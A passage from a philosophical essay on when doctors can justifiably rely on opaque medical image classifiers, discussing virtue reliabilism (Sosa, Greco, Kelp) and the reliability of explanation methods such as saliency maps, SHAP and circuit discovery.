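and outputs "1" if z is above 0.5. When x and y are both 1, z is 1.3, and an explanation could correctly report that y contributed to it. But if y had been 0, z would have been 1 and the output would have been the same. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. The model uses an irrelevant feature and is never wrong. A heat map that highlights a printed label could be reporting a similarly harmless influence, and removing the label would show whether it was.

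Explanation is still useful for deciding what to alter. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness relative to specific changes, so researchers have to choose which changes to test. If 20 features of a photograph could each be present or absent, there would be over a million combinations to test. If an explanation correctly showed that only three features affect the output, there would be only eight combinations to test. But once researchers have tested a change thoroughly, the explanation adds no evidence about that change beyond the test results.

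Some changes to an image are hard to make realistically. To find out whether the classifier would call a benign mole "melanoma" in the same surroundings, researchers need a realistic picture of a benign mole with the same skin, lighting and label. They could paste a benign mole into the original picture, but the edges of the pasted patch might affect the output. If an explanation traced the original output to the mole's border, it would give them some evidence about how the classifier would treat the picture they could not make.

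Neither method shows how likely a possibility is at a particular hospital. To learn whether confusing SARS with Covid-19 makes a model's outputs unsafe there, researchers would have to find out how many of the hospital's patients have SARS.

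## Virtue reliabilism and stable competence

The person with the broken thermometer has a safe belief only because of the hidden helper. Cases like this lead virtue reliabilists to look for reliability in the believer. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from one of the believer's reliable abilities, and that it is knowledge if it is true because of that ability. Ernest Sosa first sketched the view in 1980, and John Greco is another of its leading defenders.

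### From processes to abilities

Greco objects to process reliabilism on the grounds that some processes, however reliable, are too strange or too fleeting to give anyone knowledge. *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions* credits the philosopher Alvin Plantinga with an example of a strange process, in which a man has a brain lesion that causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for the belief, but the process that produces it cannot go wrong. An example of a fleeting process would be a classifier that identifies melanoma by the time stamp on each photograph, during a week when a clinic happens to photograph its melanoma patients before noon and everyone else afterwards. The classifier is right all week but stops being reliable when the timetable changes.

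Sosa (1991) defines an ability, or intellectual virtue, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*. A person has one if, because of her inner nature I and her environment E, she would most likely be right about any proposition in a field F when she is in conditions C with respect to it. For example, someone with good eyes and a healthy brain (I), on the surface of the earth (E), would most likely be right about the colours and simple shapes (F) of things she sees at arm's length in good light (C). She keeps this ability in the dark, because she would still most likely be right if the light were good.

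Things with different inner natures can have the same ability. A ball and a cylinder can both roll down a slope, and Martians with quite different eyes might see colours as well as people do.

Abilities defined in this way are relative to conditions. In *How to Be a Reliabilist*, Kelp counts this as an advantage over process reliabilism. In Kelp's example, edible chanterelles look the same as poisonous jack-o'-lantern mushrooms, and the two grow together nearly everywhere, so judging them by their look is an unreliable process in the world as a whole. But no jack-o'-lanterns grow on one remote island, and an islander who has never left it seems justified in believing, by its look, that a chanterelle she picks is edible. She has a reliable ability in her own conditions. A classifier could likewise have an ability at some hospitals that it lacks at others.

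### Apt belief and the parts of a competence

Sosa later compared believing with archery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A belief is apt if it is true because the believer is competent. Suppose Mary glances at a man in her husband's usual chair, mistakes him for her husband and believes that her husband is in the room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is in another chair, out of her sight. Mary has good eyesight, but it does not explain why her belief is true, so the belief is not apt.

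A complete competence has a seat, a shape and a situation. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) describes the seat as the person's innermost competence, the shape as her overall inner state and the situation as the external circumstances. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa gives the example of an archer, where the seat is skill, the shape is being alert instead of tired, and the situation includes the distance and light.

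Shape and situation can combine in endless ways, so something has to determine which combinations matter. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa holds that this depends partly on the conditions in which a society values good performance. People care about how well someone sees when she is sober, alert and in good light, so they judge her eyesight by how well she sees in those conditions.

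Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. A person has reflective knowledge when she also aptly believes that her belief is apt. Her belief is fully apt if her view of her own competence also guides her in forming it, as when a doctor believes a model's output because she has competently judged that the photograph is clear enough to rely on.

Since 2007, Sosa has not required knowledge to be safe. An archer's skilful shot is apt even if a gust of wind nearly spoiled it. By analogy, a classifier's correct output could be apt even if the nurse nearly cropped half the mole out of the picture. Pino, in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, argues that the situation condition already includes safety, so requiring safety separately adds little.

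### Two classifiers with the same score

The two mole classifiers discussed earlier each get 950 of the same 1,000 photographs right. The lesion reader responds to the borders and colours of moles, while the label reader responds to a label printed by the hospital that supplied most of the melanoma photographs.

| | Lesion reader | Label reader |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Variables that detect borders and colours | Variables that detect printed text |
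| Shape | The software runs as its developers intended | The software runs as its developers intended |
| Situation for detecting melanoma | Sharp photographs in good light | Photographs from a group of hospitals where labels and melanomas go together |
| What else it can detect | Irregular borders on other marks | Printed labels, wherever they are legible |

The label reader clearly has a competence for detecting labels. Read literally, Sosa's 1991 definition implies that it also has a competence for detecting melanoma in the environment where its developers tested it, because its inner nature would most likely lead it to correct answers there.

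Sosa has two ways to resist this. In 1991, he added that a person's ability must not be grossly defective compared with that of a relevant group, for instance by working only in a very restricted environment. The label reader fails this test when compared with other classifiers or with dermatologists. Sosa later appealed to what a society values, which gives the same result because hospitals want a classifier that works wherever patients turn up. Both answers depend on people's comparisons and interests, however. An explanation can show what the label reader responds to, but doctors still have to say which competence they need.

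Some of the lesion reader's correct outputs may not be apt. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 photographs are so blurred that no border is visible, and the lesion reader outputs "benign" for all of them. If three of these moles are melanomas, the other 27 outputs are correct. Those 27 successes don't come from its ability to detect borders, so at most 923 of its 950 correct outputs are apt.

Sosa's later definition of a competence, as a disposition to succeed when one tries, needs adjustment for models. A classifier does not try in the ordinary sense, but receiving a photograph can play the role of trying. The adjustment is harder for language models. Huang and colleagues told a network to pretend that it did not know the Harry Potter books. If it had then failed to name the right book, that would not have shown that it was unable to. A test of a language model's competence therefore has to use prompts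 that call for a right answer.

### Abilities that come from learning

Kelp agrees with Sosa that justified beliefs are competent ones, but thinks Sosa's definition of competence is incomplete because abilities belong to particular ways of doing things, such as shooting right-handed. An archer who shoots superbly with her right hand and badly with her left might vow never to shoot right-handed again. If she then tried to hit the target, she would use her left hand and miss, yet she would still have the ability to hit it right-handed. Kelp's view brings back part of process reliabilism, since a way of forming beliefs is a type of process.

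Kelp argues that a way of doing something can succeed reliably without being an ability. He imagines an archer who shoots only when he sees a work by his favourite sculptor, and then fires straight up. The sculptor's only remaining work stands at a range where hidden helpers guide every such arrow to the target. The archer always hits the target, but he lacks the ability to do so because neither learning nor natural selection has shaped how he shoots to make him succeed. He could also acquire the ability without changing how he shoots, by finding out that his method works at that range.

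On Kelp's account, a person is justified in believing p if and only if she forms the belief by exercising an ability to form true beliefs, under certain conditions, about a range of propositions that includes p. The clairvoyant's beliefs are not justified, because nothing tuned her visions to the truth and she has no evidence that they are accurate.

Kelp does not discuss machine-learning models. Training looks like a clear case of tuning, but it tuned the label reader as well as the lesion reader. Kelp also holds that people can exercise an ability in unsuitable conditions. If a scientist secretly puts someone's brain in a vat and feeds it false experiences, the victim's belief that it is 7:45 is still justified, because she forms it in the way she learned in normal conditions. By the same reasoning, the label reader would still be exercising its ability at a hospital with no labels, where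 it outputs "benign" for every mole. This may be right for a blameless victim of deception, but it does not help a dermatologist deciding whether to believe the output, because she also needs to know that the conditions are suitable.

A history of training may not be necessary for a model's competence either. Ohlhorst suggests in *Virtues for AI* that a system could be very well suited to classifying minerals even if nobody had designed it for that or ever used it that way, and counts this as a virtue of the system. This seems right for models, since geologists who tested the system on enough minerals could rely on it whatever its origin. Kelp could agree that the geologists had then acquired an ability, since finding out that a method works is one of his two kinds of tuning.

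### Instruments and experts

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers), but argues that this justification differs from the kind they have for relying on an instrument or an expert. He also thinks a good test score is not enough. Training can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in use, and events that are rare in a test set may be fairly common in the world.

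Duede distinguishes instruments that work by a physical process from those that follow a procedure based on theory. In a Geiger counter, which is the first kind, radiation frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. People can trust such instruments without understanding them, as seventeenth-century astronomers trusted telescopes although they could not fully explain refraction. They need good reason to believe that a physical process connects the instrument to the world, and they must also know its limits. A computer simulation is the second kind, and people trust it because they know which mathematical principles it uses and when those principles apply. According to Duede, a deep-learning model is a mathematical function, so no physical process accounts for its reliability, and nobody knows what principles it has learned.

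Trust in experts ultimately depends on their reasons. A physicist can believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true, but somebody must have checked the proof. Duede argues that even if a model had reasons for its outputs, nobody could check them. Heat maps only help people estimate how changing the input would change the output, which is not how scientists assess a colleague's claim. He concludes that relying on deep learning requires a new category of justification, and thinks that experiments on the models are a promising source of it.

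The contrast with physical instruments seems overstated. Light from the mole reaches the camera and affects the lesion reader's output, so there is a causal path from the mole to the word "melanoma". Duede would reply that this output depends on a learned function, whereas mercury always expands when heated. But the function is also fixed once training ends. The relationship between photographs and disease is what changes between hospitals, and doctors can investigate that by testing the model in new places, much as astronomers learned the limits of their telescopes.

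Duede's contrast with simulations depends on the state of research. The small networks that Gross and colleagues studied already resemble a simulation whose principles people understand. Large image classifiers do not yet, so his description still fits them.

Virtue reliabilism may make a new category unnecessary. A competence can rest on a physical mechanism, a procedure or a capacity for reasoning, as long as it makes success likely in the right conditions. On this view, scientists have to find out what a classifier is competent to do and in which conditions, but they do not have to decide whether it is more like a thermometer or a colleague.

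### The model, the user and the research group

Sosa and Greco developed their theories for people, so when a dermatologist relies on a classifier, it is unclear whether the competence belongs to the model, the dermatologist or the group that built and checked the model.

Ohlhorst argues that models can have reliabilist virtues, which require only that a system reliably produce something valuable, such as true outputs. Other virtues, such as intellectual humility, require good motivation, and Ohlhorst doubts that many existing systems can have those. One of his examples is IBM's Watson, which was meant to diagnose cancer. It is trained only on particular kinds of data, so it may produce arbitrary outputs for anything else, such as black-and-white photographs of the Teletubbies. Ohlhorst therefore recommends what Sosa calls auxiliary competences, which put someone in a better position to form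 true beliefs but don't produce them directly. His example is a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia. A program that rejected blurred photographs would similarly help the lesion reader, and would have removed its 27 lucky successes.

The user contributes a competence of her own. Suppose the lesion reader is right about 96 of 100 sharp photographs and 12 of 20 blurred ones. A doctor who believes every output will be right 90% of the time (108 of 120), while one who believes only the outputs for sharp photographs will be right 96% of the time.

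But the dermatologist's success is still due mostly to the classifier. In a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Morris arrives in Chicago, asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and gets excellent directions. He then seems to know where the tower is, although the passer-by's knowledge explains most of his success. Lackey concludes that people do not deserve credit for everything they know. Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit for a success that comes from a competence spread over several people, just as a quarterback deserves partial credit for a touchdown that comes from the whole team's competence. Greco thinks that the speaker and hearer achieve such knowledge together by cooperating intentionally. A dermatologist could cooperate in that way with the developers, but presumably not with the classifier.

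Some philosophers would instead count the classifier as part of the dermatologist's own ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that a tool can form part of a person's cognitive abilities if it is suitably integrated with her. Palermos connects this idea with Greco's work on how a person's abilities fit together. The classifier is much more plausibly part of a doctor's ability if she has used it for years and learned where it fails than if she installed it yesterday.

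The research group's competence is distinct from the classifier's. Suppose two groups independently train and release the same lesion reader. One group always tests its models on photographs without labels and would have rejected a label reader, while the other never runs this test and was lucky. A doctor using either group's classifier is equally likely to be right about her next patient, since both detect melanoma equally well. But if both groups train a new version next year, the second is more likely to release a label reader. Duede's point that models with equal scores can behave differently in use makes this a realistic worry. Anyone deciding whether to install updates automatically should therefore care about the group's competence, even if the current model works well.

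### What an explanation contributes

Explanations can help locate the seat of a competence. If switching off the variables that respond to borders stops a classifier from recognising melanomas, and switching off others does not, the seat of its competence probably includes the border variables.

An explanation can also indicate the conditions a competence depends on. Kelp distinguishes shape from situation by asking whether a person can still use her ability. An archer who is too drunk to shoot as she usually does is in the wrong shape. If someone removes the target while her arrow is in the air, she has used her ability in the wrong situation. Models can fail in both ways. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, unfamiliar Chinese names seem to have disrupted the network's computation. The lung model's spot detector, by contrast, could work as usual and still mistake a healed infection for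 a tumour.

The two kinds of failure also have different remedies. Developers might fix the first by retraining the network or changing its inputs. For the second, they would need to find other evidence that distinguishes tumours from healed infections. A record of errors may not show which kind of failure occurred, but checking the internal variables might.

Finally, an explanation can help someone reach Sosa's reflective level. To believe competently that an output is apt, the dermatologist needs evidence about why the classifier is right as well as how often. An explanation could provide that evidence, but so could testing the classifier with the labels removed. Animal knowledge does not require such evidence, so Sosa's view does not support strict explanationism about all knowledge.

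Sosa also gives a reliabilist reason to value reflection. He imagines a creature that detects food much as a thermometer detects heat, and knows nothing about how it does so. Its beliefs about food may be reliable, but an adult who knows something about nutrition and perception will probably be more reliable. The doctor who believes only the outputs about sharp photographs has a similar advantage.

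### Credit without praise

Virtue reliabilists often describe knowledge as a success for which the knower deserves credit, and it seems odd to give credit to a classifier. Wayne Riggs distinguishes deserving praise for a success from merely having the success attributable to you. A knife deserves no praise for cutting well, but its sharpness explains why it does. In the same way, a classifier's correct output can be attributable to its ability to detect borders.

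A related objection is that aptness adds nothing to a correct output. Linda Zagzebski, another virtue epistemologist, points out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having been made by a reliable machine. Similarly, once the classifier has correctly identified a patient's melanoma, the patient gains nothing from learning that the output was apt. But as with safety, the dermatologist does not yet know which outputs are correct. Evidence that past successes came from reading moles gives her a reason to expect the classifier to succeed on unlabelled cases too.

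Some critics deny that knowledge requires reliable abilities. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, about 80% of participants said that someone knew something through perception or memory, whether that person was right 90% of the time or only 10%. These results are evidence about how people use the word "know", but they give a dermatologist no reason to believe the output of a classifier that is usually wrong.

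### The generality problem again

A version of the generality problem also arises for competences. The lesion reader's competence could be described as detecting melanoma, detecting it in sharp photographs, or detecting it in sharp photographs of pale skin, and its success rate may differ for each. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One’s Competences Successfully and Aptly*, raise the related difficulty that whether a performance counts as apt depends heavily on how one describes it.

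Kelp leaves the problem unsolved but argues that it is less worrying than it looks. It arises for every kind of skilled performance, including archery, and people can usually tell who has an ability even if they can't specify the relevant type of process. For example, they don't need a theory of how apple recognition works to find out who can recognise apples.

This is reassuring about archers and apples because people already have a good idea of what the ability is and which conditions affect it. They know much less about an opaque classifier. Anyone who watched the lesion reader and the label reader work through the original 1,000 photographs could easily conclude that both could recognise melanoma. An explanation helps by showing which differences between photographs affect the classifier. It cannot settle how broadly to describe the competence, but a hospital can partly settle that by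 specifying the patients and cameras it wants the classifier to handle.

### Whether behaviour is enough

If an archer hits the target day after day, in wind and calm, people conclude that she has a stable ability. They don't inspect her muscles first. A sceptic about explanation can say that developers should judge classifiers in the same way, by testing them in many conditions and counting their successes. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to be right in certain conditions, and the most direct way to test for a disposition is to create those conditions and see what happens.

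This is correct about conditions that people have tested, where an explanation adds no further evidence once there are enough results. Sosa's ball and cylinder show what such tests can miss. If someone always places the cylinder so that it can roll, it will go down the slope just as the ball does, however often she repeats the test. If she turns it to point down the slope, it may slide or stay where it is, but it will not roll. Someone who knew the cylinder's shape could predict this without trying it, by relying on her experience of how other objects roll. Researchers have much less experience of how a network's internal variables affect its behaviour in new conditions.

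It would also be unreasonable to require a model to be stable in all conditions, because people are not. The philosopher Mark Alfano cites psychological studies in which trivial factors, such as a person's mood or whether everyone else in the room agreed, substantially influenced what people believed. If competence required immunity to such influences, few doctors would be competent. A hospital choosing between a dermatologist and a classifier should ask how much each one's accuracy varies under the conditions that occur there. It can measure this by testing both on the same patients, on busy and quiet days and with old and new cameras.

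## Whether explanations are themselves reliable

A heat map, like a classifier, can be wrong, so if the dermatologist treats a map as evidence about the classifier, she needs some reason to trust the program that drew it. Critics think this undermines the middle position, because her only reason may be another track record, this time the program's.

### The regress objection

Durán and Jongsma objected that a program that displays the workings of an opaque classifier may be opaque too. If people also had to see how that program works, they would need another program to explain it, then another to explain that one, and so on.

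A reliabilist can stop this regress by requiring only that P be reliable. A critic can accept this and argue instead:

1. An explanation of A is evidence only for someone who has reason to think that P is reliable.
2. That reason must be either an explanation of P or P's track record.
3. An explanation of P would have to come from another method, which raises the same problem.
4. If P's track record is enough for relying on P, A's track record is enough for relying on A, and nobody needs P.

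The fourth premise is false because P's record and the mole classifier's record can cover different conditions. The classifier may have no record at a hospital that doesn't print labels, while P has a long record of finding shortcuts that researchers planted in other classifiers. Similarly, a doctor can have good evidence that a blood test is accurate before she knows anything about a new patient's blood.

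The dermatologist doesn't need to be sure that P works, either, for a flag to count as evidence. In the worked example, a method flagged 70% of classifiers with a shortcut and 20% of the others, so a flag raised the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 60%. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that P works like this and a 50% chance that its maps have nothing to do with the classifier, in which case it flags 30% of both kinds. The probability of a flag is then 50% if there is a shortcut and 25% if there isn't, so a flag raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to about 46%, instead of 60%.

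Durán also objects that using transparency to justify a model's outputs is circular. He argues that Wu and Zhang cannot justify the outputs of their "criminal" face network by citing the same functions that produced them. This is right if they offer only a description of the computation, but someone can combine that description with knowledge about crime, as Durán allows in a footnote. A defender of post-hoc explanation could argue that the network ignored scientifically important aspects of the photographs, and use this to support a claim about whether its outputs were justified.

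### Destroying what a network has learned

Whether an explanation method is reliable is an empirical question, and an influential early test was simple. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heat map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced an image classifier's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned settings remained, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage.

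In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

Maps based on simple gradients and maps from a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant of GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network.

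Integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank reference image, had a mixed result. Where a pixel matches the blank image, the product is zero whatever the gradient is, so the object's outline tends to remain visible. A viewer could still make out a bird in the map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the pattern of positive and negative scores lost almost all correlation with the original as soon as the top layers were randomised, which anyone judging the maps by eye could have missed.

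The tests can reveal that a method ignores the network, but a method that passes may still misreport what the network does. Failing them also does not prove that a method is useless. In the 2022 experiments with planted hospital tags, for example, guided backpropagation was slightly better on average than the other heat-map methods at distinguishing models that used the tag from models that ignored it. The dermatologist also wants to distinguish between two trained classifiers, not between a trained network and a random one.

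### What attribution scores leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can fail for a deeper reason. A feature attribution method gives each feature j of an input x a score φⱼ. The method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over some baseline inputs:

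Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

A method is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that divides an output among the input features. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on the Covid-19 networks, also has both because it is integrated gradients with randomly drawn baseline images.

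Suppose a patient's photograph includes a printed label with a darkness of 5, on a scale from 0 (no label) to 10 (black). The baseline is a photograph with no label. Four classifiers each add the label's contribution to a melanoma score that otherwise depends on the mole.

| Label's contribution as it gets darker | Attribution to the label at darkness 5 | Effect of darkening it slightly |
|---|---|---|
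| Rises by 1 per step | 5 | Score rises |
| Rises to 8 at darkness 2, then falls by 1 per step | 5 | Score falls |
| Rises to 5 at darkness 3, then stays level | 5 | None |
| Rises to 4 at darkness 1, then falls by 1 per step | 0 | Score falls |

Completeness and linearity force the attribution to equal the contribution at 5 minus the contribution at 0, so it cannot reflect what happens just around 5. Suppose someone who sees an attribution of 5 answers "the score will rise" with probability p. She is right about the first classifier with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she had guessed without seeing the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same holds for any rule that uses only the output of a complete and linear method, as long as the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions. Neural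 networks of ordinary size can represent such functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of a real inference that this result affects. A study of clinical trials concluded that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival if its Shapley value (the score that SHAP approximates) was close to zero. The fourth classifier shows why this conclusion does not follow.

The theorem, however, shows only that no rule works for every possible model. It does not establish how often a rule works for the models that training actually produces, which is mostly what a reliabilist cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues report that these methods also fail on average for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. But in Cardozo and colleagues' experiments, a second classifier could use heat maps to recognise models with a planted shortcut about 80% of the time.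 The value of a heat map therefore seems to depend heavily on the question and the models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. This also helps with the regress, because the researcher does not need an opaque program P. If she removes the label from a photograph and runs the classifier again, she relies only on the two outputs and her judgement that she removed nothing else.

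### Faithful maps that people misread

More recent work has shown that a map can mislead people even when it describes the model accurately. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the right answer but help a model interpret other variables. Suppose each photograph of a mole includes a white card. The mole's redness in the photograph is its true redness plus a tint from the lamp, and the card shows only the tint. A good classifier would subtract the card's redness from the mole's. The card's redness is not associated with melanoma, but gradients, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods would still give the card a non-zero score.

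The paper treats such scores as a defect, which is fair if people want to know which features are associated with the disease. But the scores correctly show which features the classifier uses. A dermatologist who saw the card highlighted might assume it was a shortcut, even though removing it would make the classifier less accurate.

Explanations can also vary between models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* compares networks trained on the same data, from different random starting points, to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). All of the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. This could mean that the maps were poor, or that the networks had learned to use different parts of the recording.

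*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some variation of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a mole's width and the irregularity of its border nearly always go together in the training photographs, and one good classifier relies mainly on width while another relies mainly on irregularity. A faithful ranking of features puts width first for one classifier and irregularity first for the other, while a stable ranking has the same order for both. No method can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two features unranked.

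Someone looking for signs of melanoma in general might average explanations over many classifiers, giving up faithfulness to any single one. A dermatologist who wants to know about the classifier in her hospital has to give up stability instead. If the developers retrain that classifier, she will need a new explanation even if its test score stays the same.

### Criteria for robust explanations

Researchers usually cannot look up the correct explanation of a model to check whether a method has found it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that explanations should therefore at least be robust, in two respects. *Explanation method robustness* concerns a single method. Let z be an input together with the model's output for it, and X(z) the explanation the method gives. With suitable measures of distance d′ and d, the method should satisfy

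d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ,

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′.

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. Because two different cases can sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge allow a weaker version of the second condition, which only requires that clearly different cases be unlikely to get the same explanation. The same conditions apply to whole models, so the methods that gave trained and random networks the same maps in 2018 failed the second one.

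*Explanatory robustness* requires several methods with the same goal to agree about the same case, and to give different explanations for different cases. Schuster and Boge cite evidence that SHAP and another popular method, LIME, rarely agree. They think each method should be robust individually before its agreement with others counts, since the agreement might otherwise be a fluke.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they don't make the same mistakes. If each method has the flag rates from the worked example and their errors are independent, two flags raise the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 84%. If the second method always repeats the first, two flags raise it only to 60%, the same as one flag. Agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients is probably closer to the second case than it looks, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to both.

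Under the criterion for whole models, similar models should get similar explanations. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing models by the probabilities they assign to their outputs. Suppose the lesion reader and the label reader give almost identical outputs for all 1,000 original photographs. They would count as similar on those photographs, so a method that met the criterion would give them similar explanations and hide from the dermatologist that one relies on the lesion and the other on the label. Schuster and Boge accept that some comparisons may need to consider a model's internal design. Comparing the classifiers on photographs without labels would also solve the problem.

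Schuster and Boge say that consistency does not ensure correctness, but call it "in general the only available means" of making explanations more trustworthy. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers can build models for which they know the correct explanation.

### Models with known mechanisms

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that perform a particular task. It tests them on ordinary language models in which earlier researchers had identified circuits, such as one for finding the unrepeated name, and on networks from InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial networks whose computations are known in advance. To evaluate a proposed circuit, the researchers replace the signals on all the connections outside it and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

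The artificial networks provide a much stronger test of correctness than the ordinary models, because the "answer" for an ordinary model is an earlier explanation, which may be mistaken or incomplete. The paper therefore does not assume that the published circuit must outperform its rivals, and it allows that different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour.

An explanation method that works on artificial networks may not work on the networks people use, which is another form of distribution shift. A hospital could test the method on networks closer to its own by training copies of its classifier on the original clinics' photographs. Half the copies would be trained with printed labels that predict melanoma, and half with labels added at random. If the method's explanations distinguish the two groups of copies, the method has worked on classifiers very similar to the one in use. The test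 requires no diagnoses from new patients, but it covers only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to plant.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues more broadly for relying on explanation methods that have passed suitable tests. Oh applies Durán's reliability indicators to the methods themselves, so that they are justified by technical validation, scientific practice and the scrutiny of other researchers. Oh also reports proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and exactly faithful is computationally intractable. If so, most usable explanations will be approximations, and people will need to know how often and in what ways those approximations are wrong.

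### Judging a mechanistic explanation

Reproducing a network's behaviour is not enough to show that a circuit is the right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a further test, completeness, which here means that the circuit and the whole network respond alike when researchers remove the same components from both. For a circuit C in a network M, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

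should be small for every set K of components in C, where F measures performance on the task.

Suppose the lung model has a spot detector and a backup that does the same job, but the proposed circuit includes only the spot detector. The circuit and the whole model both classify 95% of scans correctly. When researchers switch the spot detector off, the circuit's accuracy falls to 50%, while the backup keeps the model at 93%. The 43-point difference shows that the explanation is incomplete. Researchers also want a circuit to contain nothing unnecessary, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit cannot always meet all these requirements at once. Programs that search for circuits usually find only approximate solutions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to provide circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

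Two explanations can pass the available tests and still contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose an Explanatory Virtues Framework for choosing between them. An explanation must first be valid, meaning that it concerns the model itself, refers to real things inside it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes predictions that could turn out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would then compare valid explanations by their virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. These include accuracy, simplicity, consistency, appeal to general laws and the ability to account for many observations together.

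One virtue is being "hard to vary". If Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity, E is hard to vary when no small change to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E).

For example, researchers may claim that the mole classifier relies on printed labels and then find that removing the label from ten photographs changes only seven outputs. They could make the claim fit the results by adding that the classifier ignores labels in the other three photographs. If this addition improves the fit by 5 bits but takes 12 bits to describe, the expression falls by 7, and they should reject it.

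The virtue most useful to the dermatologist is fruitfulness, the probability an explanation gives to data that were not available when researchers proposed it. If the classifier responds to borders, blurring a mole's border should often change the output, while cropping out the label should not. She can check a hundred such predictions in an afternoon without a biopsy. If the predictions hold up, she can trust the explanation even when she knows little about the method that suggested it.

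Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate existing methods by which virtues they take into account. They find that circuit explanations do well on accuracy but poorly on fruitfulness and on unifying different tasks. Compact proofs cover many of the virtues, and their bounds also measure how good an explanation is. These ratings are the authors' judgements and do not measure how often each method produces true explanations. It is also uncertain whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more likely to be true, since nothing in training requires a network to work in a way people find simple.

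### From the model to the disease

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that however reliable the classifier and however faithful the explanation, researchers cannot conclude from this that they have learned how melanoma works. Testing reliability means comparing the model's outputs with what happens in the world, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model, so neither test checks whether the model works the way the disease does.

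One example concerns the position of patients in chest X-rays. Suppose a certain posture is correlated with Covid-19 in every population that researchers can test. A model that responds to posture will then have the same validation results as one that responds to the disease, and testing more such populations will not distinguish them. A single patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person would reveal the difference. Researchers could create such a case by editing an image, or find one in a ward that positions everyone the same way, but either approach requires some knowledge of the disease or the ward.

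Oh and Jin imagine two models that match the world on every possible input. One works the same way as the phenomenon, while the other produces the same outputs through a different process. Both are reliable and both can have faithful explanations, so a scientist who knows only this about her model cannot tell which of the two she has. Designing the model to follow a known causal structure would help, but the scientist would have to supply that structure herself, and the model could still carry out each step differently from the phenomenon.

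They conclude that an explanation's reliability and faithfulness cannot establish how a phenomenon actually works, though the explanation can suggest how it might work if other evidence supports it.

Part of Oh and Jin's argument relies on too strong a principle, that credentials cannot justify a true belief if they would be equally good were the belief false. The dermatologist has the same test results whether the classifier is right or wrong about her next patient, yet Oh and Jin agree that reliability can justify believing predictions. They could argue instead that reliability and faithfulness are no more probable if the model works like the disease than if it doesn't. Someone could dispute this by showing that models that succeed in many different conditions usually share the structure of what they predict. But that would be a further fact about models, which supports Oh and Jin's view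 that the missing premise has to come from elsewhere.

This argument does not refute the middle position, because people who hold it use an explanation to judge whether a model will be right, not to discover how a disease works. Two models that give the same output for every input are equally reliable in every hospital, so the difference between Oh and Jin's two perfect models cannot affect whether a doctor should believe their outputs.

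The posture example matters more because those two models would stop agreeing in a ward that positions all its patients the same way. If an explanation showed that a model responds to posture, the ward's doctors would have reason to doubt it, as long as they know how they position their patients. The middle position therefore also needs a premise from outside the model, but one about the ward and its patients rather than how the disease works.
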